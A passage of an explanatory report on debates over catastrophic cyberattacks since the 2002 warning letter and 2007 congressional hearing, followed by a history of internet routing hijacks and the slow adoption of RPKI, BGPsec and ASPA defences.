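The White House agreed that the problem was real but did not start the crash programme the signers wanted. Some of the signers formed a group, Professionals for Cyber Defense, and in September 2002 decided to write the plan an enemy might follow, which they named Dark Angel. According to Saydjari's testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, seven people spent about a month on it. One was an expert in planning military campaigns, and the others knew finance, electric power or transport.

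They gave their imaginary attacker $500 million, three years to prepare and 30 days to carry out the attack. He could recruit insiders, tamper with software before its makers delivered it, and use physical force against the hardest targets. The planners relied only on unclassified vulnerabilities. Saydjari told Congress that such an attack could leave the country without power, banking or communications for months.

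He said the group showed the plan to experts in each industry, who confirmed its main points and likely effects, though some consequences remained uncertain. The group offered officials a limited review but did not publish the plan, so outsiders could not tell what the experts had doubted. Checking each part separately also doesn't show how likely they are all to work. If a campaign depends on ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, it has about an 11 per cent chance of succeeding (0.8^10). A patient attacker would prepare alternatives, which raises the odds but also the cost.

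Saydjari's estimates of that cost had changed a lot. The 2002 letter put it at far less than the price of one army tank. In a 2003 interview, Frontline's *O. Sami Saydjari*, he estimated that cutting off power to the whole country for two weeks would take about 300 people and three years. He put the price at tens of millions of dollars at one point and half a million at another. By 2007 his figure was $500 million, roughly a hundred times the price of a tank. Saydjari still thought al-Qaeda could afford that, though most terrorist groups could not.

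In the same interview he acknowledged that "nobody has developed the scientific case for it." His most reasonable request to Congress was for a study to settle the matter. The study would have taken 300 experts nine months and cost about $70 million, with separate teams to write an attack plan, demonstrate parts of it and review the results.

Saydjari was also asking for far more than a study. He compared the 2002 letter to the one Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt in 1939 about nuclear weapons, and called for a "Cyber Manhattan Project". It would start with $500 million, grow to several billion, and produce a first working defence in about three years. An office of about 200 people would direct it and report to the White House. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect, since the project would have no single product like a bomb and would never be finished. Einstein could also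 cite recent uranium experiments that made a chain reaction look likely, while nobody had tested Saydjari's plan.

### Geer's five priorities

In his prepared testimony, Geer gave first priority to better measurement and described no scenario. He wanted only measures that would help someone decide what to do next. He thought that grading agencies on their paperwork kept them "procedurally correct but factually stupid". He suggested that Congress begin by reviewing what specialists already knew how to measure and how well each measure predicted the future. Existing estimates varied widely. He calculated that about 30 per cent of desktop computers were running something their owners did not want, while other estimates ranged from 40 per cent to three-quarters. At the 2003 meeting in Virginia, he had proposed that within ten years specialists should be able to manage information risk as rigorously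 as banks managed financial risk. Many of the participants later judged that this goal had not been met.

His second concern was the shortage of skilled people, which he said was drawing in charlatans. Training enough specialists from scratch would take too long, so he wanted to recruit people from fields with similar problems, such as public health, civil engineering, insurance and aircraft design. Most of the best people in security had come from other fields, and he thought this was why things were not worse.

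Third, Geer warned that unseen threats mattered more than visible ones. Attackers were now professionals with plenty of places to hide, and companies had competed by adding features until nobody understood the whole of any leading product. He wanted Congress to stop accepting ignorance of a vulnerability as an excuse, so that companies would have a reason to look for vulnerabilities. He did not expect Congress to make software simpler. The blog post *Second of the Three Wise Men* praised his testimony but objected that nobody blames a carmaker when someone drops a boulder on a car from a bridge. The comparison works for unusual attacks, but a company that knows attacks are common and leaves out basic protections deserves some of the blame. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 moved in Geer's direction by requiring manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities in their products.

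The fourth priority was sharing information about attacks. A company that knows only about attacks on itself cannot tell whether it is the sole target or one of many. Geer's model was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He attributed its success to compulsory reporting of certain infectious diseases by doctors, analysts who use long records to tell a real outbreak from a chance cluster, and expert teams that travel to serious outbreaks. He thought compulsory reporting mattered most.

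Companies had no such duty, and Geer argued that their lawyers were right to block reports. Suppose a report would save each of 1,000 other companies $1,000 but carries a 5 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost the reporting company $2 million. The other companies would gain $1 million in total, while the reporting company would lose $100,000 on average. Its lawyer should therefore block the report even though the country would benefit from it. No security chief outranks the lawyer, and a promise of confidentiality would not change the lawyer's advice.

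Geer therefore wanted research into software that would remove anything from a report that could identify its source. Anyone could inspect the software, so the lawyer would not have to trust a promise of anonymity. Removing identifying information is hard because the details that make a report useful may also reveal who sent it. Congress later made some reporting mandatory through a 2022 law that requires companies running critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours, though the agency was still writing the detailed rules more than three years later.

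Geer's last priority was accountability, which he thought should partly replace access control. Access control means deciding in advance who may do what. A company with 10,000 employees and a million files has up to ten billion such decisions to make, and doubling both numbers quadruples the total. A record of how people use the files grows only as fast as the use. Geer wanted companies to keep such records so that they could reconstruct any misuse and hold someone responsible. He disliked the surveillance this involved and asked that it follow data instead of people. Accountability would work best against insiders. Lewis told the same hearing that someone who broke into a network from overseas ran almost no risk of punishment.

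### The argument over luck

When the chairman, James Langevin, asked the others whether they agreed with Saydjari, Geer described a disaster that could have happened in 2001. A week after the attacks of 11 September, the Nimda worm spread faster than any before it and left a hidden entrance on each computer it infected. An older virus made computers repeatedly dial 911, the emergency number. If someone had used Nimda's entrances to spread that virus, Geer said, emergency lines across the country would have failed within hours. He said the country had escaped through "dumb luck", so nobody should take comfort from the lack of a disaster.

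Geer had shown that a disaster was possible, but not how close it had come. Nobody is known to have tried to cause one, and perhaps few of the people able to do so wanted to. Johansmeyer (2025) makes a related point about near misses in *Lights Out*, a study of cyberattacks and blackouts, observing that people often say an attack could have been worse but seldom that it could have been milder.

Lewis, who blamed past exaggeration for the public's indifference, called these threats "weapons of mass annoyance". He cited American studies of bombing in the Second World War, which had found countries much harder to cripple than planners expected. He said that Charlotte, North Carolina, had once lost power for a week after snow, and hardly anyone elsewhere had noticed. In his view, only a few networks, such as electricity, telephones and finance, were connected tightly enough for an attack to have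 national effects. He also questioned what an enemy would gain, since China would enrage the United States by disrupting its traffic lights for a week but would not stop its aircraft carriers.

Saydjari pointed to the seniority of the people who had signed the letter and to the experts who had checked the plan. Maughan sided with Saydjari. In his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Lewis argued that extra money would not improve security while responsibility was scattered across agencies. His proposals were modest. He wanted the government to hold senior officials accountable for break-ins and to favour software from companies with good development practices.

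### What the government did

Saydjari's group had briefed the Department of Homeland Security on Dark Angel in the spring of 2005. He said officials listened politely, but he saw no follow-up. Maughan said the briefing had gone to another part of the department, but he supported a national assessment of the threat.

In April 2008, a year after the hearing, the homeland security secretary, Michael Chertoff, used the language of the 2002 letter when he compared a new federal programme to the Manhattan Project (Naraine, 2008, *Chertoff Describes 'Manhattan Project' for Cyber-defenses*). Mike McConnell, a former National Security Agency director who had signed the letter, had become director of national intelligence in 2007 and pressed Bush for such a programme. The new programme concentrated on the government's own networks, so it was closer to what Lewis had asked for than to Saydjari's plan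 for the whole country.

By 2010 the United States also had a military Cyber Command and a White House cybersecurity coordinator. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) suggests that frightening scenarios helped bring these about. Foreign spies had also actually broken into the military's classified networks in 2008, and defence officials later described the break-in as a turning point that led to Cyber Command.

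### Attacks since 2007

Two days after the hearing, cyberattacks began to disrupt websites in Estonia. The speaker of the country's parliament compared them to a nuclear explosion. A scientist at the NATO cyber defence centre in Tallinn later described the immediate effects as "minimal" or "nonexistent", according to Lawson.

Other events supported part of Saydjari's case. He had told Congress that an attacker could wreck generators by sending them harmful commands. Engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory had done this to a large diesel generator in a test the month before, though the public did not learn of it until September. In 2009 and 2010 the Stuxnet worm made Iranian centrifuges spin at erratic speeds until they broke. The Cato Institute's *Dealing with Cyberattacks* puts the loss at up to 10 per cent of Iran's enrichment capacity.

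The closest thing to the feared attack on a power grid happened in Ukraine in December 2015, when Russian hackers cut power to about 230,000 people for one to six hours. In April 2022, during its full-scale invasion, Russia tried to black out about 2 million people with software that would also have slowed repairs, but the defenders stopped it. That November, Russian missiles and drones left 4.5 million people without electricity.

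| Power cut | Cause | Reach | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern US and Canada, 2003 | Accident | 50 million people | One to two days | Under $10 billion |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Cyberattack | 230,000 people | One to six hours | No estimate |
| Louisiana, 2021 | Hurricane Ida | Over 1 million households | More than a week for many | $27–40 billion, including other storm damage |
| Scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's, 2015 | Imagined cyberattack | 93 million people | One day to several weeks | $243 billion to over $1 trillion |

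Johansmeyer finds the Lloyd's figures implausible because the scenario affects about twice as many people as the 2003 blackout but costs at least 24 times as much. The scenario's longer power cut explains much of the gap. The 2003 blackout cost up to about $130 per person per day. At that rate, two weeks without power for 93 million people would cost about $170 billion, not far below the bottom of the Lloyd's range. The underlying disagreement is about whether hackers can keep the power off for weeks. The Idaho test and Stuxnet show that hackers can destroy machines, but nobody has yet destroyed enough of them at once to cut a country's power for weeks.

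Lewis had also told Congress that cybersecurity was "primarily a spy story". The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database* recorded 13,327 events between 2014 and 2023, most commonly theft of information. Disruptive attacks rose sharply in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and fell back the following year. Many of the thieves were presumably criminals rather than spies, but the balance between theft and disruption is consistent with Lewis's view.

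### Counting the losses

Tom Johansmeyer, who came to the subject from the insurance industry, has tried to add up the cost of the worst events. Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) defines a cyber catastrophe as an event that costs more than $800 million in today's dollars and has a significant number of victims. Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026) counts 24 since 1998. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* gives a total of $326.4 billion for 1998 to 2024, or about $13 billion per event. That total is within the range that the 2002 letter forecast for a single attack. Attacks by governments account for only about $40 billion over 26 years, going by the title of Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*.

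These catastrophes also seem to have become less costly. The Loop's *Surprising stats* covers 21 of the events and places about 93 per cent of their losses between 1998 and 2008. Two email worms, SoBig and MyDoom, account for $131.8 billion of the $310.4 billion total. Johansmeyer concedes he had to rely on judgement because there was no benchmark for the original estimates. His figure for MyDoom, $66.6 billion, is about three times the Computing Research Association's, which was already implausibly high. Without the two worms, the early period still accounts for about 88 per cent of the remaining losses, but the other early estimates may also be inflated.

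The recent figures may be too low. The Loop puts the combined cost of the four latest events, including the CrowdStrike failure, at $5.7 billion. Parametrix's estimate for CrowdStrike alone was nearly that high, and each of the other three must have cost at least $800 million to be on the list. Johansmeyer later gave War on the Rocks a figure of $8–10 billion for the four. An event must also have many victims to be on the list, so an attack on one company can do national damage without counting as a catastrophe. For example, an attack in August 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, and Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes effects throughout the British economy.

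The data aren't good enough to show a precise trend, but even with generous corrections, no cyberattack has caused losses close to those in the 2002 letter. Johansmeyer partly credits better defences.

### The sceptics and their critics

Lawson assumed for the sake of argument that a cyberattack could knock out a country's infrastructure, and asked whether society would then collapse. Military planners in the 1920s and 1930s had expected bombing to paralyse industrial countries within days. In the Second World War people kept working under far heavier bombing than the planners had imagined, and even in Hiroshima some electricity was back within a day. Disaster sociologists have found that panic is rare and that survivors mostly help one another. During the 2003 blackout, New Yorkers directed traffic themselves.

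Lawson also found an earlier version of Geer's warning about absent evidence. When New York had blackouts in the 1930s without serious disorder, the air-power theorists replied that a deliberate attack would be different. Lawson feared that similar thinking about computers would encourage military control of the internet and make cyberattacks more likely to lead to armed conflict.

This is good evidence against social collapse, but a country can avoid collapse and still suffer terribly. Bombing killed hundreds of thousands of people in Germany and Japan. Blackouts are not always peaceful, and rioting may have caused up to 80 per cent of the economic damage from New York's 1977 blackout. After most disasters, unaffected regions send help, but a nationwide blackout would leave no unaffected region to send it.

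The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2011) that an act of war has to be violent, serve a purpose and have a political aim, and that no cyberattack had ever met all three conditions. He classed the known attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. John Stone replied in *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2013) that an act of war need not kill anyone, and that destroying things can be enough. Their dispute is largely about the word "war", and a months-long power cut would be a disaster whether or not it counted as an act of war.

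In *Cybersecurity is not very important* (2019), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko observed that computers had been insecure for decades, yet the economy had prospered because people coped with improvised fixes and protections borrowed from the physical world. He expected this to continue. His argument explains why ordinary losses have stayed tolerable, but it does little to rule out a rare event much larger than those people have learned to cope with. In *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, Eling urges insurers and governments to prepare for such events.

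Lewis returned to the subject in 2020 in CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*. He wrote that most governments and all terrorist groups lacked the skill for a catastrophic attack, that criminals saw no profit in one, and that the few governments capable of one feared massive retaliation. He also recalled that someone who wrote one of the first warnings, in the 1990s, later admitted hoping to scare people into acting.

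Sceptics can overstate their case too. Lewis wrote that nobody died in the 2003 blackout, but Lawson cites a report that attributes as many as eleven deaths to it. Lewis also wrote that no cyberattack had ever killed anyone. In 2025 a London hospital trust found that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death.

Lewis's argument about retaliation depends on circumstances. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) suggests that cyberattacks may relieve tension between governments in quiet times but add to it in a crisis. A government that expects war anyway has less to lose. Russia was already at war with Ukraine in 2022 and still achieved little against the power grid, which supports Lewis. But Russia could also fire missiles at Ukraine, which no country could do to the United States without risking nuclear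 war.

### Does the quiet count against the warning?

Saydjari gave Congress three reasons why no major cyberattack had happened. A serious attack would take years to prepare, an enemy could use it only once and so would keep it hidden, and in the meantime the enemy would learn more by spying. All three reasons are plausible, but there would also have been no attack if no enemy intended one, so the absence of an attack by 2007 could not show whether Saydjari was right.

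The 2002 letter went further and cited estimates of "a high probability" of a serious attack on critical infrastructure "within the next few years". Suppose that meant a 70 per cent chance within five years, or about 21 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of getting from 2002 to 2026 without such an attack would be 0.3 per cent. If better defences cut the yearly risk by three-quarters from 2008 onwards, the chance rises to about 9 per cent. The absence of such an attack is strong evidence against the letter's forecast, even allowing for better defences.

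The signers could reply that they never defined "serious". In 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major East Coast fuel supply for several days, and some people would count that as serious. But the attack came nineteen years after the letter and cost far less than several hundred billion dollars.

The same quiet years are also compatible with a smaller risk. If the chance of a national disaster is 2 per cent a year, there is a 62 per cent chance of having none in 24 years. A risk of that size would still justify heavy spending, and $70 million for a study would have been cheap. Geer's priorities are easier to defend because none of them depended on a date or a particular attack. Better measurements and shared reports would have helped people find out whether the yearly risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent, and would have been useful in either case.

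AI may now be changing the risk. In March 2026 the reinsurer Munich Re warned that AI was making attacks more sophisticated and more expensive for their victims, according to The Star's *Munich Re* (2026). Saydjari's 2003 estimate was 300 skilled people working for three years. If AI could do nine-tenths of that work, 30 people could mount the same attack in the same time. That would weaken Lewis's point that most groups lack the skill. Governments would have as much reason to fear retaliation as before, so the greater worry would be small groups that do not care about retaliation and have so far lacked the people.

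## Internet routing: a known weakness and decades of repair

Most of the attacks that witnesses described to Congress in 2007 had never happened, so sceptics could reasonably ask for evidence. But an accident in 1997 had already shown operators around the world what could go wrong with internet routing. BGP, the internet's routing protocol, gives a network no way to check whether a neighbour's announcement is true. Engineers had designed a thorough repair by 2000, but almost nobody adopted it. A narrower repair took until 2024 to cover half of the internet's routes.

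### How a false announcement draws traffic

An ordinary internet address is a 32-bit number, written as four numbers from 0 to 255. Networks announce addresses in blocks. The block 203.0.112.0/22 contains every address that starts with the same 22 bits as 203.0.112.0. The other ten bits can vary, so the block has 2^10, or 1,024, addresses. A /24 block has 256, so a larger number after the slash means a smaller block.

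Suppose a university holds this /22 block and its network has the number 100. It announces the block to its provider, network 200, which passes the announcement to network 300. Each network adds its own number to the front of the path, so 300's neighbours receive "300 200 100". The last number is the *origin*, the network where the traffic should go.

Now network 400 also announces the university's block as its own. Other things being equal, a router chooses the shorter path, so networks close to 400 send it the university's traffic, while those close to the university still deliver it correctly. Network 400 can draw traffic from more networks by announcing 203.0.113.0/24, a quarter of the university's block. Routers always use the most specific block that contains the destination address, however long the path. Every router that accepts the announcement will therefore send 400 the traffic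 for those 256 addresses.

This is a *route hijack*, a deliberate or accidental false BGP announcement that draws traffic to the wrong network. Network 400 can then discard the traffic, read whatever is unencrypted, or impersonate the university's website.

### The AS7007 accident

On 25 April 1997 a router at AS7007, a small American provider, received about 23,000 routes from a customer. (Operators write network numbers with the prefix AS, for "autonomous system".) Vincent Bono, who ran the provider's network, explained what happened next in an email to other operators (Bono (1997), in *7007 Explanation and Apology*). His staff had not filtered this customer's announcements. For reasons he could not explain, the router split the address blocks into smaller ones and deleted the paths, so AS7007 appeared to be the origin of them all. The router then announced them to Sprint, one of the largest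 carriers.

The announcements began at about 11:30 in the morning. An alarm went off when a second router at the company received more than 73,000 routes, and at 11:45 staff shut down the connection to Sprint. Other providers kept calling to complain, so at 12:15 the staff unplugged everything. Ten minutes later Sprint called to report that it could still see the routes, even though the router they came from had no power. Sprint's own routers were still circulating them, and its technicians could not clear them. Some routes remained elsewhere until about seven in the evening.

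In *Wow, AS7007!*, a mailing-list reply sent the same day, network operator Van Allen (1997) expected press coverage because the accident confirmed a saying that "nearly anyone with a BGP router in hand" could wreck the global routing tables.

### Thirty minutes to take down the internet

On 19 May 1998 seven members of L0pht, a Boston-area hacker group, testified to a Senate committee under their hacker names. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, the chairman, Fred Thompson, asked whether the seven of them could make the internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. Mudge, the group's spokesman, replied that one of them could do it with a few packets of data. He said that weaknesses in old protocols made it easy to cut the big carriers off from one another for as long as the attackers liked. He thought people would need a few days to work out what was happening.

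Mudge did not name BGP in that exchange or demonstrate the attack. CBS News reported at the time that internet security experts thought the group's claims might be hyperbole. CyberTalk (2018) connected the exchange to BGP when summarizing a Washington Post report on the group's return to Congress twenty years later.

The AS7007 incident makes the first half of the claim believable, since one router accidentally caused worldwide trouble within half an hour. The second half is more doubtful, because operators had contained most of the damage by that evening, and an attacker who wanted to keep the carriers disconnected from each other would have needed a new way in each time operators cut him off. Nobody is known to have tried this against the whole United States.

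Warnings like this had little effect, even after an afternoon of lost connections, which had not been visible enough to prompt action. Another witness, the computer scientist Peter Neumann, offered the senators an explanation for the weak response to warnings. *Weak Computer Security in the Government* (1998), the committee's summary of the hearing, records his view that few people would admit the need for drastic action before a highly visible disaster.

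### Pakistan and YouTube

In February 2008 the government of Pakistan ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. As Bellovin described in *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), Pakistan Telecom set up its own machines with YouTube's addresses to receive its customers' requests, instead of using the obvious method of filtering out those addresses. The route to these machines should have stayed inside Pakistan, but the company also announced it to PCCW Global, an international carrier, which passed it on to the rest of the world.

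RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, reconstructed the next two hours in its study *YouTube Hijacking*. YouTube normally announced the block 208.65.152.0/22. At 18:47 UTC on 24 February, Pakistan Telecom announced 208.65.153.0/24, the quarter of that block that contained the website's addresses. The false route reached its full extent within two minutes.

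YouTube took 80 minutes to respond. At 20:07 it announced the same /24 block, which restored traffic from networks that had a shorter path to YouTube than to Pakistan. At 20:18 it announced the two /25 halves of the block, which were more specific. But many networks refuse blocks smaller than a /24. Only 21 of the networks that report to RIPE NCC carried a /25, compared with 105 for the /24. The hijack ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew the route.

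CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* attributed the failure to PCCW, which had not checked its customer's announcement. Bono had apologised for the same omission eleven years earlier.

### Filters

The oldest defence is filtering, in which a provider lists the address blocks each customer may announce and rejects all other announcements. Bono's company put filters on all its connections after the accident, and a filter at PCCW would have kept the false YouTube route inside Pakistan.

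Providers can build these lists from internet routing registries, which Snijders, a routing engineer, describes as plain-text databases. Their entries carry no cryptographic proof that the right person made them, and many are out of date. Filters also work best close to the source of the mistake. PCCW could have known which addresses belonged to Pakistan Telecom, but a carrier on another continent received the route from PCCW along with many genuine ones. Without a reliable worldwide list, that carrier had no good way to identify the false one.

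### S-BGP and the research budget

In 2000, researchers at the American company BBN published a much more ambitious design called Secure BGP, or S-BGP. The holder of an address block would sign a statement of which network could originate it. Every network along the path would then sign the announcement and the number of the network it was sending it to. In the example, the university (100) would sign an announcement addressed to 200, and 200 would sign one addressed to 300. Network 400 could not claim to be the university's neighbour, because the university would not have signed an announcement addressed to 400.

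In *Beyond Origin Validation*, an account of their survey of routing security, Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues (2026) write that S-BGP and two similar designs offered stronger guarantees than anything now in use but "went nowhere".

The US government was meanwhile spending very little on the problem. In the House Committee on Homeland Security record of the April 2007 hearing, Langevin said that year's research budget had cut routing money from $2.4 million to zero. He called such cuts "a serious strategic error" ten months before YouTube went offline.

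The funding cut probably explains little of the delay, though it looks foolish in hindsight. Good designs already existed, and the hard part was persuading tens of thousands of independent networks to use one. More money might have paid for tools that made adoption easier.

### Signed records of who holds what

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which engineers introduced in 2008 and standardised in 2012, kept only the first part of S-BGP. The five regional registries that allocate internet addresses now issue certificates to the organisations holding those addresses. A holder can then sign a *route origin authorisation*, a record that lists an address block, the network that may originate it, and a maximum prefix length, which sets the smallest block that network may announce.

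To check announcements against these records, a network runs a separate program called a validator, which downloads the records from all five registries, verifies the signatures and gives the network's routers a simple list. In *route origin validation*, the routers compare each BGP announcement with the list and reject it if the originating network is not authorised. Under the rule set out in *RoVista* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an announcement is valid if a record covers the block, names the same origin and allows a block that small. It is invalid if records cover the block but none of them matches, and unknown if no record covers the block. Routers normally accept routes whose status is unknown.

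Suppose YouTube (AS36561) had signed a record in 2008 for 208.65.152.0/22 with a maximum length of 24.

| Announcement | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 208.65.152.0/22 from AS36561 | Valid | Right origin, permitted size |
| 208.65.153.0/24 from AS17557 (Pakistan Telecom) | Invalid | Wrong origin |
| 208.65.153.0/25 from AS36561 | Invalid | Right origin, but the block is too small |

Any network that checked routes would have discarded the Pakistani one. It would also have discarded the /25 blocks that YouTube announced in the emergency, so address holders have to decide in advance which announcements they may need to make.

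RPKI was easier to adopt than S-BGP because it left BGP messages unchanged. Address holders could sign records before anyone checked them, and a network could start checking them without waiting for its neighbours.

### A false path that ends in the right origin

Route origin validation checks only the last number in the path, and the sender can put any numbers in the path. Even after the university has signed a record, network 400 can announce the university's block with the path "400 100". The origin is correct, so every validator will accept the route as valid.

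Thieves did this to Amazon on 17 August 2022. Amazon announced 44.224.0.0/11, a block of about 2 million addresses, some of which served Celer Bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between systems. The attackers used a British hosting company's network to announce 44.235.216.0/24, a smaller block within it, with one of Amazon's network numbers as the origin. For about two and a half hours, they sent some of Celer's users to a fake website and stole roughly $235,000. These details come from analyses by the network-monitoring company Kentik and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, cited in *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026), an article by Ipregistry, which sells data about internet addresses.

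Amazon's records made the theft easier by allowing blocks as small as a /24. If they had allowed only the /11, the attackers' /24 would have been invalid. The attackers could still have announced the whole /11 with a forged path, but that route would have competed with Amazon's genuine one and captured only part of the traffic.

### BGPsec

BGPsec, which became a standard in 2017, revived the other half of S-BGP. Each network signs the announcement for the next one, so a forged path like "400 100" fails because the university never signed an announcement for 400. Router makers have implemented BGPsec, but Servillo and his colleagues call it "essentially undeployed".

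A single network without BGPsec breaks the chain of signatures. If half of all networks adopt it at random, a path through four networks has about a 6 per cent chance (0.5^4) of being fully signed. Even at 90 per cent adoption, only about two-thirds of such paths would be fully signed. Real adopters would include the big carriers that many paths share, which would improve the odds, but the first networks to adopt would still gain almost nothing.

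Networks that adopt path checking would also have to keep accepting unsigned routes to reach everyone else, so an attacker could leave the signatures out. Servillo and colleagues cite a survey of 100 operators which found that partial path checking protects well if routers prefer secure routes, but much less well if they prefer short ones.

Ipregistry blames BGPsec's failure on the burden of signing at every step. Servillo and his colleagues think modern routers can handle the cryptography, and that managing keys and records is now the greater burden, especially for small networks with few staff.

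### ASPA

Autonomous System Provider Authorisation (ASPA) is a more modest way to check paths. A network signs a list of its providers, the networks it pays to connect it to the rest of the internet. Bruijnzeels (2026) explained to Finnish network operators in *ASPA* that a router can then check any two neighbouring networks in a path and find that the second is a listed provider of the first, that it is not, or that the first has published no list.

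Suppose the university lists 200 as its only provider. The attacker's path "400 100" now fails because 400 is not on the list. The attacker can try "400 200 100" instead. The step from 100 to 200 passes, but the longer path attracts less traffic, according to APNIC (2026), the registry for Asia and the Pacific. The longer path fails if 200 has published its own list and left out 400. The extra length reduces the attacker's traffic only if the university's signed record forbids smaller address blocks, because routers prefer a more specific block regardless of its path.

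ASPA also catches *route leaks*, in which a network passes on a genuine route to another network that should not receive it. For example, a company that pays two providers might accidentally announce the first provider's routes to the second and end up carrying traffic between them. Route origin validation accepts these routes because their origin is correct. ASPA exposes the leak because the first provider does not list the company as one of its providers. According to Servillo and his colleagues, analysis suggests that leaks could affect up to 96 per cent fewer networks if well-placed networks adopted ASPA. This projected reduction has not been observed in practice.

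Very few networks use ASPA yet. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) put the share of networks with a published list at about 0.5 per cent in early 2026. By 26 July it was 2.5 per cent, or 2,229 networks, according to figures Ipregistry took from the carrier Hurricane Electric. Servillo and his colleagues give 1,314, presumably from an earlier count. All these figures count published lists, which have no effect until other networks check them. The technical standards were still drafts in March, according to Noction's *ASPA RPKI Cryptographic Upgrade for BGP Path Security* (2026). All five registries have committed to supporting ASPA by the end of 2026, according to ARIN's *NRO RPKI Program* (2025), and three did so by July.

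### Attacks that involve no false claim

Some routing failures involve no false claim about who holds an address or how to reach it. On 20 May 2025, a network in the Asia-Pacific region sent out an announcement with a corrupted optional field. Cisco and Nokia routers discarded the bad field, as the standard requires, but Juniper routers passed it on unchanged. Arista routers reset their connections in response, which disrupted Starlink and Disney, among others. The routing system produced more than 150,000 updates in ten seconds.

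The mixture of router makers kept the fault from bringing down every router, which supports the case for diversity. But it also let a flaw in one company's products disrupt networks far from the source, because Juniper's routers carried the bad field to Arista's.

An attacker could also flood routers with genuine address blocks. In IPv6, the newer address system, a single /29 block contains 524,288 /48 blocks. The whole IPv6 routing table has about 219,000 entries, so one network could more than triple it by announcing them all. A router can limit how many blocks it accepts from a neighbour, but a tight limit would also cut off neighbours that were growing normally. Servillo and his colleagues describe an operator's protection as "a max-prefix limit and a hope". They concede that nearly every incident of this kind has an innocent explanation, and that they may be overstating the risk.

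Finally, signatures apply only to announcements, so the packets themselves can still take another route. In *Where Did My Packet Go?*, van Hove warns that a network that checks origins cannot be sure where its packets will end up. It may reject a false /24 and send its traffic towards the genuine /22, but if the next network has accepted the false /24, that network will still deliver the traffic to the hijacker.

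### Why adoption took so long

According to Cloudflare, the basic difficulty with RPKI is that signing records is useful only if other networks check them, and checking is useful only if others have signed.

Signing is easier to justify than checking because, as Hermoso (2026) observes in *Routing security in APAC*, it is low-risk and has clear benefits for the address holder. Checking mostly protects other people's addresses, and a provider that checks will cut off a paying customer whose records contain a mistake. Some providers therefore check selectively. Chung, one of the RoVista researchers, reported that AT&T dropped invalid routes from other carriers but not from its own customers.

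Larger networks have a stronger incentive to check announcements. Suppose false announcements cost internet users $100 million a year, spread evenly, and a network that checks prevents a share of this equal to its share of traffic. A network with a thousandth of the traffic prevents $100,000 of harm, but only a thousandth of that, $100, would have fallen on its own customers. If checking costs $20,000 a year, its operator has no selfish reason to do it. A carrier with a fifth of the traffic prevents $20 million of harm, $4 million of it to its own customers, so it would gain even if checking cost $2 million a year. Under these assumptions, the benefit to a network's own customers grows with the square of its share of traffic.

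Real networks roughly follow this pattern. In *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer*, Hlavacek, Shulman and colleagues (2023) found that large networks and internet providers were more likely to check routes than networks at the edge of the internet. They attribute this to money, because providers are paid to carry traffic and lose income when a hijack diverts it.

Legal concerns also slowed the repair. Madory and Snijders (2024), in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, explain that ARIN, the North American registry, feared lawsuits over errors in its data. Before networks used its records, ARIN asked them to accept a long agreement that protected the registry, and some refused. ARIN's records therefore protected their holders slightly less well than European records did.

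### What changed

Progress came mainly from the largest carriers. About fifteen companies can reach the whole internet without paying anyone else to carry their traffic, and by April 2024 all but one of them were rejecting invalid routes. A false route that they reject does not spread easily between regions, so many small networks are protected without doing anything.

Madory and Snijders measured the effect by counting how many of the networks that report to a public archive had received each invalid route. The average fell from 82.5 networks at the start of 2022 to 62.5 in April 2024. The set of invalid routes kept changing, so they also tracked routes that engineers had made invalid on purpose, alongside valid ones for comparison. The deliberately invalid routes showed a similar decline. This is much better evidence than an absence of disasters, because these routes spread less far than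 the valid ones and differed from them mainly in having the wrong record.

Internet exchanges, the sites where many networks connect, made less difference. Many exchanges run a shared server that passes routes between members and drops invalid ones, but members also connect to each other directly. Hlavacek and his colleagues found that at the five largest exchanges, an average direct connection carried 3.4 times as many paths as one through the shared server. They concluded that checking routes at exchanges protects members locally but does almost nothing to stop a hijack from spreading worldwide.

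Operators also put pressure on one another. Networks that join an initiative called Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) publicly commit to filtering and other good practices. In 2024 signed records covered 71 per cent of participants' routes, compared with about half worldwide, although careful networks were probably more likely to join. In Indonesia the national address registry worked with an internet exchange to sign more than 90 per cent of the country's routes and reject invalid ones, according to *Routing Security SIG at APRICOT 2026, Jakarta, Indonesia* (2026), a report on a meeting of operators.

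Governments and big customers later began pushing for adoption too. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) notes that some cloud companies now require customers to sign records for their addresses before using certain services. In 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed requiring internet providers to draw up plans for adopting RPKI.

Gouda and colleagues also calculated that ten organisations could raise the world's signed share by 7 percentage points for ordinary addresses and 19 for IPv6. In China, a few large holders soon produced a rapid increase. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that the signed share of Chinese routes rose from 4 to 81 per cent between April and July 2026. Most of the increase came from a few very large records, one of which grew from 69 entries to 19,975. The increase raised the Asia-Pacific region's signed share from 55 to 77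 per cent.

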